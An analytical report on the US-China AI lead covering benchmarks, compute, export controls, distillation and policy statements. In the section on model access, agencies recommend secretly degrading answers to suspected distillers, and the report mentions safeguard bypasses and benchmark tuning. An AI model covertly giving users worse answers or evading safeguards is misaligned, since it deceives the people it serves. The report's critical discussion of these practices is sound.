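Many news reports give the gap as a percentage of a score. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7%, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. Bloomberg Intelligence then found a record low of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, called a gap of around 3% the lowest on record. These figures can't all be on the same scale, because 6% would not be a record low after 2.7%. A percentage also depends on how hard the test is. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 are 3 points apart on the mathematics test above and 34 apart on PortBench.

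Two months later the gap looked much wider. On 8 December 2026 the top ten models in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, were all American. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model had 47. In January the gap had been 4 points, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

Part of this change came from the tests rather than the models, so the January gap is not comparable with the December one. Artificial Analysis revised its tests in late October, and unpublished questions now count for 60% of the score. The entrepreneur Qi (2026) points out in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that one Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version but dropped sharply on the new one. Qi thinks the new tests are better because they include more of the long, difficult work that people now want from AI.

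New models also widened the gap from 12 points to 18 in just over a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. EconoTimes still reported a gap of 11 to 12 points on 4 December, so even well-informed readers could have had very different figures in mind that week. Ahmed (2026) warned in a news analysis, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

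Comparing models on cost gives yet another result. In May, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. By December, Huxiu reported, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at about $1 a task, while the Chinese GLM-5.4 scored 42 at about $5. A country with weaker but cheaper models can still run many copies of them, so losing its cost advantage would matter almost as much as falling behind in ability.

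### A much larger gap in compute

The United States has a much larger lead in compute than in models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May that argues for tighter export controls, cites an analysis estimating that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The analysis appears to be by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. It is a forecast based on the two chipmakers' announced product plans, so changes in either company's production would alter it.

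An output of 4% means that Nvidia makes 25 times as much as Huawei, but this is not the ratio between the two countries. Google and Amazon also make AI chips, Huawei is not China's only chipmaker, and Chinese companies use many American chips. Estimates of the ratio between the computing power each country can use are lower. Parrack's figure is about nine to one in favor of the United States, and Anthropic cites a study that projects a ratio of about 11 if Washington tightens its controls. The gap between individual companies can be larger. Huxiu reports that one leading American laboratory has over 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek.

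A country with a ninth of the compute can still be only months behind, partly because matching a result takes less compute than achieving it first. Scher and colleagues cited a rate of improvement in methods that cuts the compute needed to a third each year. If methods improve at that rate, a country that reaches the leader's level seven months later needs only about half the compute the leader used, provided it has learned the better methods. The leader also can't use all its chips for training, since it needs many of them for experiments and for serving customers.

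Chinese companies also get help from American technology. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. This is possible because American law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Anthropic cites both examples and says distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, also helps Chinese companies. Leading developers are trying to block the practice.

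How long the model gap stays small depends on which of these explanations matters most. If Chinese progress relies on smuggled chips and copied answers, stopping both could widen the gap considerably, and Anthropic thinks it could reach 12 to 24 months. If the gap is small mainly because catching up takes few resources, enforcement would achieve less. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, which is a reason for caution about its forecast. It also argues that compute will matter more as AI systems do more of the research. The widening in late 2026 fits this argument, but a cluster of American releases would also widen the gap for a month or two.

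### Companies that change places

The leading American companies are too close to rank reliably. According to Mantell and Stewart, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October 2026 with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. That 3-point gap represents less than three months of progress at the usual rate. It is also within the margin of error, since Epoch's 90% confidence interval for an earlier Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is nearly 5 points wide.

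A single release can change which company leads. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September, and Argon scored 9 points higher about a month later, a gain that would have taken about eight months at the trend rate. By December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 3 points ahead of the best OpenAI and Google models on the Artificial Analysis index. The public rankings were also out of date for the two weeks before Argon's public release, because Google had already given it to selected partners.

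### What outsiders can't see

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. In an unusual arrangement, staff from the independent evaluator METR worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on some of these models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. That last figure may be lower because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.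 If so, such tuning distorts comparisons among American companies as well as comparisons with China.

Results from internal models make this acceleration hard to dispute, but the public could easily have missed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once in 2026 and otherwise kept the same pace.

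Faster progress also shortens the time that a given lead in points represents. An 8-point lead equals about seven months at 14 points a year, but only about three and a half months at twice that rate. METR measured Anthropic's speed, not its lead, and had no similar access to Anthropic's rivals, which may have accelerated too.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". By the definition used earlier, this is a small entry restriction, because it withholds knowledge that would make rivals' research cheaper. It may also be good for safety if it slows the race. But rivals then know that Anthropic has sped up and cannot judge by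 how much, so they may assume the worst. Hidden progress also makes pacing harder to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Publishing everything would not remove the doubt, because METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. Anthropic had also been more confident in public than in private. In the public version of its August risk report, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it called a speed-up of more than two plausible, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

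China's position may also become harder to judge. Anthropic notes that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving from open releases to keeping their best models proprietary. Distillation also makes comparison harder, because a model trained on another's answers may do well on familiar questions without being as good at new ones. METR staff report in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that even released models are becoming harder to assess.

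### Whether the lead is long enough to spend

A fair estimate of the American lead over China in released models in late 2026 is three to nine months. The two-month estimate depends on tests that DeepSeek chose, and the 14-month estimate is the largest gap since 2023, not a recent figure. Unreleased models could move the true gap outside this range. But a Chinese company would erase the American lead only if it had a secret model several months better than any it has released and American companies had nothing similar in reserve. METR's work at Anthropic makes the second condition implausible.

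The United States can be fairly sure that it is ahead, but not that it is far enough ahead to pause. If it paused for six months while China kept advancing at the pace American companies had set, a nine-month lead would shrink to three months. A three-month lead would disappear halfway through the pause, and China would finish three months ahead. If a shortage of compute held China to half that pace, a three-month lead would last the full six months. The decision to pause therefore depends as much on how fast the trailing country can advance as on how far behind it is, but benchmarks measure only the size of the gap.

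For the leading American companies, the range of possible leads includes zero. A company that is 3 points ahead on a public index can't rule out that a competitor is already testing something better, so it can't be sure it has any lead to give up.

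## The record of restrictions on chips, models, data and people

How fast China can close the gap depends partly on which chips, models, data and people it can get. The United States has restricted all four in recent years, and China has restricted some of its own technology and materials. Companies also restrict each other's access, mostly through contracts and pay.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

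The American controls began with finished chips and the machines that make them. In November 2026 the government extended them to chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use over the internet. The rules rate a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP of about 2,400.

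| Date | Change | Main reason that officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips such as the H100 and for tools that make advanced chips | Military modernisation and human rights abuses in China |
| October 2023 | New limits that covered chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule | Closing loopholes |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more tools, and 140 more companies on a blacklist | Hindering China's own production of advanced chips |
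| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licences in tiers | Keeping the most advanced AI in the United States and friendly countries |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers |
| May 2025 | No enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule | Its burden on companies and on relations with other countries |
| July 2025 | Permission to sell the H20 again | Keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology |
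| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200, which has over six times the H20's performance | American jobs and revenue |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Stopping Chinese companies from getting around the earlier rules |

Officials have cited the American lead both to withhold chips and to sell them. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. When the AI Diffusion Rule came out, the Associated Press reported an official estimate that the United States was six to 18 months ahead in AI and could lose that lead if rivals stockpiled chips.

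Six months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of the H20 by calling it only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. When President Trump announced the H200 sales, he likewise pointed out that American customers were already moving to newer chips that China couldn't buy. After the November 2026 rule, Representative John Moolenaar returned to the first argument, saying the rule would help protect America's lead, according to *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a statement from the Select Committee on the CCP, the House committee he chairs.

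None of these rules tightens or loosens controls when the gap between countries' models reaches a set size. The H200 rule comes closest. It lets Nvidia sell China at most half as many units of a chip as it sells in the United States, which limits the ratio between the two countries' compute rather than the gap in months between their models.

The record also fits poorly with the earlier inference that a leader gains most from shutting out a close rival. DeepSeek's R1 model showed in January 2025 how close Chinese developers were, and the government restricted the H20 in April. But it changed course in July, even though the gap was much the same. Lutnick said then that the H20 was part of a deal to get rare-earth magnets from China.

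### Smuggled and rented chips

Chips can reach China illegally through buyers in other countries. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, most likely about 140,000. The Commerce Department expected Huawei to make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. If both figures are roughly right, smuggling supplied chips on nearly the same scale as Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and many of the smuggled chips were more powerful than Huawei's.

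Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad. Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, provides them with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the new chip rule that followed a week later as the government's first policy response to the scandal.

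Before that rule, renting compute was largely outside the controls. The Commerce Department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The November rule instead controls the chips inside the data centre. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

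The threshold for significant compute is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That equals about 760 H100s. At the speed MIRI assumes for H100s in its draft treaty, that many could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about two months. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting the chips among sites that work as one system. But a company that rents from several unconnected data centres could stay below the threshold at each.

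The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers. Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to get a licence. Any effect on Chinese developers is therefore unlikely to show before 2027.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that it was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to the company. ABC News reported that Trump suggested Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. A leading country that wants several things from its rival may put off enforcing a restriction even when it believes the restriction would work.

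### Whether the controls slowed China

Several Chinese developers have said that they lack compute. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In December 2025 DeepSeek wrote that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a month later that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could put huge amounts into research.

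These statements are good evidence because companies usually want to look strong. They are not conclusive, since a company can also cite a shortage to excuse a weaker product or to ask for state support.

The best-known delay is to DeepSeek's R2 model. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train it on Huawei chips, as Chinese authorities had encouraged, but ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and one delayed model can't show how much time China as a whole has lost.

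Limits on chipmaking tools may matter more in the long run than limits on chips. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, so they make advanced chips with older machines, which costs more. The forecast mentioned earlier, that Huawei's output will fall further behind Nvidia's in 2027, implies that China is not replacing what it can't import.

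Critics of the controls argue that they have sped up China's efforts to do without American chips. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero, which left Chinese chipmakers with customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The following month, Reuters reported that Beijing had told data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Huang had an interest in selling to China, and Nvidia's loss of market share doesn't show that domestic chips made up for the lost compute. China had also been subsidising its chip industry since long before 2022.

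The same critics say the shortage made Chinese developers more efficient. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first controls, and put the cost at $5.6 million. But American developers, who had far more chips, were also finding cheaper methods at the time, so the shortage can't explain all of the gains in efficiency.

Both sides could be right about different years. In a made-up example, China without controls buys 100 units of American compute a year and makes 5 itself, and its own output doubles every two years. Controls cut its imports to 20 units a year but immediately raise its own output to 10 and make it double every year. For the first four years, China gets less new compute than it would without controls, starting with 30 units instead of 105. From the fifth year on it gets more, with 180 units instead of 120 in that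 year. If the controls raised domestic output to 10 without making it grow faster, China would get only 60 units in the fifth year.

Researchers could therefore help settle the argument by measuring how much Chinese chip production grows and estimating how much of that growth would have happened without the restrictions. They would need yearly figures for the computing power available to Chinese developers, split into domestic, imported, smuggled and rented chips. They would also need to know how many chips fail in production and how much high-bandwidth memory China can make.

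The United States let Chinese companies buy the H20 and later the H200, but their orders since then do not clearly show whether American controls had been driving them to switch to domestic chips. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H20, so their orders partly reflect Chinese policy. Without that pressure, if companies had kept ordering as many domestic chips once better American ones were available, it would have shown that the controls were not driving the switch.

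### Limits on who may use a model

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any company that is majority-owned from China or another unsupported country, wherever the company operates. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic cited the security risk that a government could force such companies to share data or help its intelligence services. It also warned that they could use Anthropic's models to improve their own and compete with American companies, which is a reason to exclude them as rivals.

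Distillation offers a way around limits on both chips and models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

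*China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' answers to train Chinese ones, a practice known as distillation. Reuters describes this as part of a Chinese effort to make up for tighter chip controls. By this account, restricting chips increased the demand for copying. Anthropic argues instead that chip controls also limit distillation, because distillation on a large scale takes advanced chips.

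DeepSeek's own work provides some of the best evidence of what distillation can do. For its R1 paper, the company trained a mid-sized model on about 800,000 examples, mostly produced with R1, and the model solved about 73% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek let it learn by trial and error instead. The campaigns that Anthropic describes involved 20 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek used examples. But DeepSeek was making a smaller copy of its own model, which is easier than catching up with a stronger one from outside.

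How much of China's AI progress depends on distillation is still unknown. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI called it the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies wrote that distillation greatly shortens development and lowers costs, and that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure leaves out the true cost of the data the company took. But as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, neither their advisory nor Anthropic's disclosures measure how much Chinese AI relies on distillation.

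The agencies' account of DeepSeek also conflicts with the models' release dates. They list American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the listed models, and two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but the list doesn't establish how much the original R1 relied on American models.

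American companies have mostly responded with technical defences. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history in ways that help to extract the model's reasoning. The agencies go further and recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful. This would raise a rival's costs, but customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without being told. Zhou adds that, as of October, the government had not put any Chinese AI company on its trade blacklist for distillation.

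### Security or exclusion

The directive of June 2026 that made Anthropic take two models offline looks more like a security measure than an attempt to shut out rivals. A US company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit software flaws, according to public reports that Mayer Brown cites. The directive covered every foreign person, including those in allied countries, which makes little sense if the aim was to hold back China in particular. It also ended quickly. Two weeks later the government let selected American operators of critical infrastructure use the stronger model, Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

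Anthropic's ownership rule is different because a Chinese-owned company can't regain access by behaving well. The rule could still be a security measure if the danger comes from what the Chinese government might demand from such companies. But Anthropic also wants to prevent competition, so the rule would probably remain useful to it even if that danger disappeared.

A security measure can shut out rivals even when that is not its purpose. When the US government approved Mythos 5 for chosen American organisations, another AI developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Foreign companies outside such groups have to wait for the best models. The capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos models have worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to develop their own versions, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid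 US rivalry* (2026).

In the June directive, the Commerce Department for the first time treated a model itself as controlled technology, and access to one over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown questions whether the department had the authority to do this, and a customer of Anthropic sued on the ground that it did not. In November the department formally removed an export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, when it repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. American policy on models has therefore been much less settled than policy on chips.

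### Restrictions on data

Reddit, the discussion site, is one platform that closed its data to AI developers who don't pay. In 2024 it licensed its posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year, then blocked most other companies from collecting them automatically. OpenAI also bought a licence, so the deal with Google did not keep out a rival that could afford one.

Many other sites have also closed their pages to AI developers. A 2024 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that over a quarter of the most important sources in C4, a widely used collection of web text, had become fully off limits to AI developers in a single year under the sites' own instructions. The effect on models seems small so far. In 2025 Dongyang Fan and colleagues trained small models with and without text from such sites, and found that leaving it out made almost no difference to general knowledge but caused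 some loss in specialised fields such as biomedicine. The restrictions probably hurt newcomers more, because established companies may have collected the same pages before they closed.

A company can also gain control of a rival's supplier. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepared training data for several of Meta's competitors. Google and OpenAI then moved to end their work with Scale because they didn't want a competitor's partner to see their plans. Meta mainly wanted Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work, so shutting rivals out may have been only a side effect. Other suppliers took over much of the work, which suggests the harm to Google and OpenAI was temporary.

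Governments restrict data mostly for security reasons. Since April 2025, an American rule has barred companies from sending China large amounts of sensitive personal data, such as the genomes of more than 100 Americans. The government feared espionage and blackmail, but it also mentioned that such data could help train AI. The effect on Chinese AI is unknown but probably limited, because most language models learn mainly from public text and code.

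### Restrictions on people

Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that this could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year. Restrictions on people can also send talent to a rival. Yu Xie and colleagues found in 2023 that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the Justice Department began a campaign against Chinese economic espionage in 2018. Most of those who left went to China. These figures cover all sciences, and the scientists may have had other reasons to leave.

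The June 2026 directive also briefly restricted people, requiring a licence before Anthropic's foreign employees could use the two models, even in the United States. Two weeks later the company got an exemption for these employees, but only for Mythos 5. A longer restriction could have slowed the leader, because American AI companies employ many foreign researchers.

Companies can delay rivals' hiring with non-competes, which forbid employees to join a competitor for a time. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain. California, where most leading American AI companies are based, doesn't enforce them. The best measurements of their effects come from older industries. After Michigan accidentally legalised non-competes in 1985, inventors there became about 8% less likely to change jobs than inventors in comparable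 states. Nobody has shown that non-competes affect the gap between AI companies.

Travel limits keep staff from leaving or taking knowledge abroad. In March 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek had told some employees to hand in their passports. The limits may protect trade secrets, but any effect on DeepSeek's position is impossible to separate from the effects of everything else the company was doing.

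Outbidding a rival for its staff is the most expensive way to take them. In 2025 Meta offered some researchers packages worth over $100 million and hired several from OpenAI, which then reviewed its own pay. The offers moved talent to Meta and raised its price for everyone, which fits the theory of raising rivals' costs. By October 2026, however, Meta was still not in the top three on Epoch AI's index.

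### China's controls on technology and materials

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of core technologies in large models trained on key sensitive national data, and in AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. It would require licences to export others, including designs for AI chips with stacked components, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

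The exemptions are broad. Foreigners could still use controlled models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The rules would not cover anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and new open-source exports would get simplified licences. A week after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews.

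China's draft therefore treats remote access the opposite way to the American directive of June. This suits China, whose companies are behind but charge less and are trying to win foreign users. Washington was worried about what foreigners could do with the strongest models available. But China may be moving towards tighter limits. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

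A country that is behind in AI models overall has less to protect, but it may still restrict exports because it has particular methods that its rivals want. Chinese analysts told Global Times that China used to import technology and now exports it too. Professor Cui Fan, one of the analysts, complained of countries that restrict Chinese research while forcing China to transfer technology, and said the list would prevent others from "cherry-picking" its best work. China's commerce ministry said that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, for example by systems that write malicious software on their own.

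China's strongest restrictions are on materials, where it leads by a wide margin. It has limited exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in some chips and sensors, and rare earths, which go into magnets and chipmaking equipment. In July 2025 it restricted the export of methods for extracting gallium and lithium and for making battery materials, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes. Controls on methods make it harder for other countries to build their own supply, much as American controls on chipmaking tools make it harder for China to produce its own chips.

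### Which restrictions answered earlier ones

Some Chinese restrictions clearly retaliate against foreign ones. For others, the only evidence is that they came soon afterwards.

| Earlier step | Chinese step | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2023: the Netherlands restricts chipmaking machines | 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | Timing |
| 2 December 2024: the United States restricts memory chips and 140 companies | 3 December 2024: ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Timing, and the ministry's criticism of American controls |
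| 29 September 2025: the United States extends its blacklist to companies at least half-owned by listed ones | 9 October 2025: rare-earth rules that reach foreign companies and include a similar 50% test | The ministry cited new American restrictions |
| 2026: the European Union sanctions 14 Chinese and Hong Kong entities | 24 July 2026: export controls on 14 EU entities | The ministry called it reciprocal |
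| 8 September 2026: US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation | 16 October 2026: draft controls on AI technologies | Timing; the ministry denies targeting any country |

The European case is the clearest, because China matched the number of entities and gave the EU's decision as its reason, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control*. The link between the distillation dispute and the October draft is the weakest. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had warned in September of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models. But a list of 40 technologies that includes solar cells and gene therapies probably took longer than a month to prepare.

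American controls would probably have grown even if China had never retaliated, because most American chip rules closed gaps that Chinese buyers or Nvidia had found in earlier ones. The Megaspeed scandal also explains the timing of Washington's remote-access rule better than retaliation does, even though Washington issued the rule on 16 November 2026, the day after public consultation on China's draft closed.

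Retaliation has sometimes won concessions. After China announced its rare-earth rules in October 2025, the two governments agreed to a truce in which Washington suspended its new ownership rule for a year and China suspended its rare-earth rules until 10 November 2026. Chambers Global Practice Guides' *International Trade* (2026) advised companies to keep following the Chinese rules anyway. The truce and the deal that reopened sales of the H20 suggest that a country that is behind in AI can loosen a leader's restrictions if it controls something else the leader needs.

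Restrictions have not stopped the two governments from cooperating on safety. In September 2026, after the distillation accusations and before China's draft, they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. These measures are far less demanding than a joint limit on development, since neither side has to give up any capability.

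## What actors who believe they lead say and do

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and President Trump rejected the call the next day. Both men believe the United States is ahead of China. Amodei thinks the country can slow down and stay ahead, while Trump thinks it would lose its lead.

### Trump's reasons for pressing on

Trump kept returning to the American lead that month, though it was never his only reason:

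- On 13 September he said he wanted to stay ahead of China because whoever wins AI wins. He also suggested that winning would help to deal with the technology's risks, Superville and Tang reported.
- On 14 September, in a live phone call to a conference in Los Angeles, he called the fears about AI "a hoax", according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.
- On 26 September, just after a summit with President Xi Jinping, he said that people who wanted to put the brakes on AI were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*).
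- On 29 September he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, as KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reported.

If a bigger lead makes its holder more careful, a president who thinks his country is far ahead should be more willing to slow down. Trump drew the opposite conclusion. But in the models where a big lead makes a leader careful, the leader wants to avoid a disaster. A leader who considers the danger a hoax has no reason to slow down for safety, however big the lead. Trump's statements therefore can't show what a government would do if it believed in both its lead and the danger.

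Trump's remarks fit better with the expectation that a bigger lead makes its holder less willing to bargain, because he gave the US lead as his reason for not combining efforts with China. He might still have refused if the two countries had been level, since he had other objections to limits on AI.

Other people who want the United States to stay ahead disagree about what that requires. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" as long as the country kept its edge. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from AEI, a conservative think tank, argues that the United States can do both if Washington also makes a serious effort to make China hold back. Leavy sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

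### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American lawmakers and experts had hoped that Trump and Xi would reach a breakthrough on AI at their three-day summit in Washington in September. Trump said afterwards that they "didn't spend that much time talking about it". The White House then announced that the two countries would open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which could help keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack.

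*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's more cautious tone. Xi has said that AI must develop under human control, and China's foreign ministry called for more exchanges and a search for consensus. In 2025, China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that would give other countries a say in the rules.

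A country that is behind has reason to favour shared rules, since they could ease its access to technology and restrain the leader. China's statements in favour of them are therefore weak evidence that it would accept a limit on its own development. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported before the summit that each government saw the other as the problem. Over the next two months, China drafted export controls on AI technology, and the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of chips abroad.

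In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't sign a slowdown agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten China with "throttling", and to give this up in exchange for a mutual slowdown. A leader that uses a restriction this way, rather than to preserve its lead, has to be willing to lift it once the laggard agrees. The United States has already traded away its control on the H20 chip for rare-earth magnets. But if China won't accept permanent second place, the United States also has to offer it a real chance of catching up, which Trump has ruled out.

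### A voluntary accord and a proposed compact

Trump did accept rules that the companies would enforce on themselves. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of checks that the companies should set up:

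1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei, who had signed it, called it only "a start". Two months later Amodei asked Congress for binding rules.

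The accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so a company could sign it without giving up a lead. It also doesn't commit any Chinese company to anything, so it can't relieve the worry that a slowdown would help China.

Britain, which trails both countries, has made a broader proposal. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Like China, Britain would benefit from rules that restrain whoever is ahead. The compact is still a proposal, and it would affect AI development most if the United States and China both joined.

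### Anthropic's case for a protected lead

Among companies, Anthropic has made the most detailed case for keeping China behind. In a May 2026 paper, it urges the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, mainly by tightening chip controls and stopping distillation.

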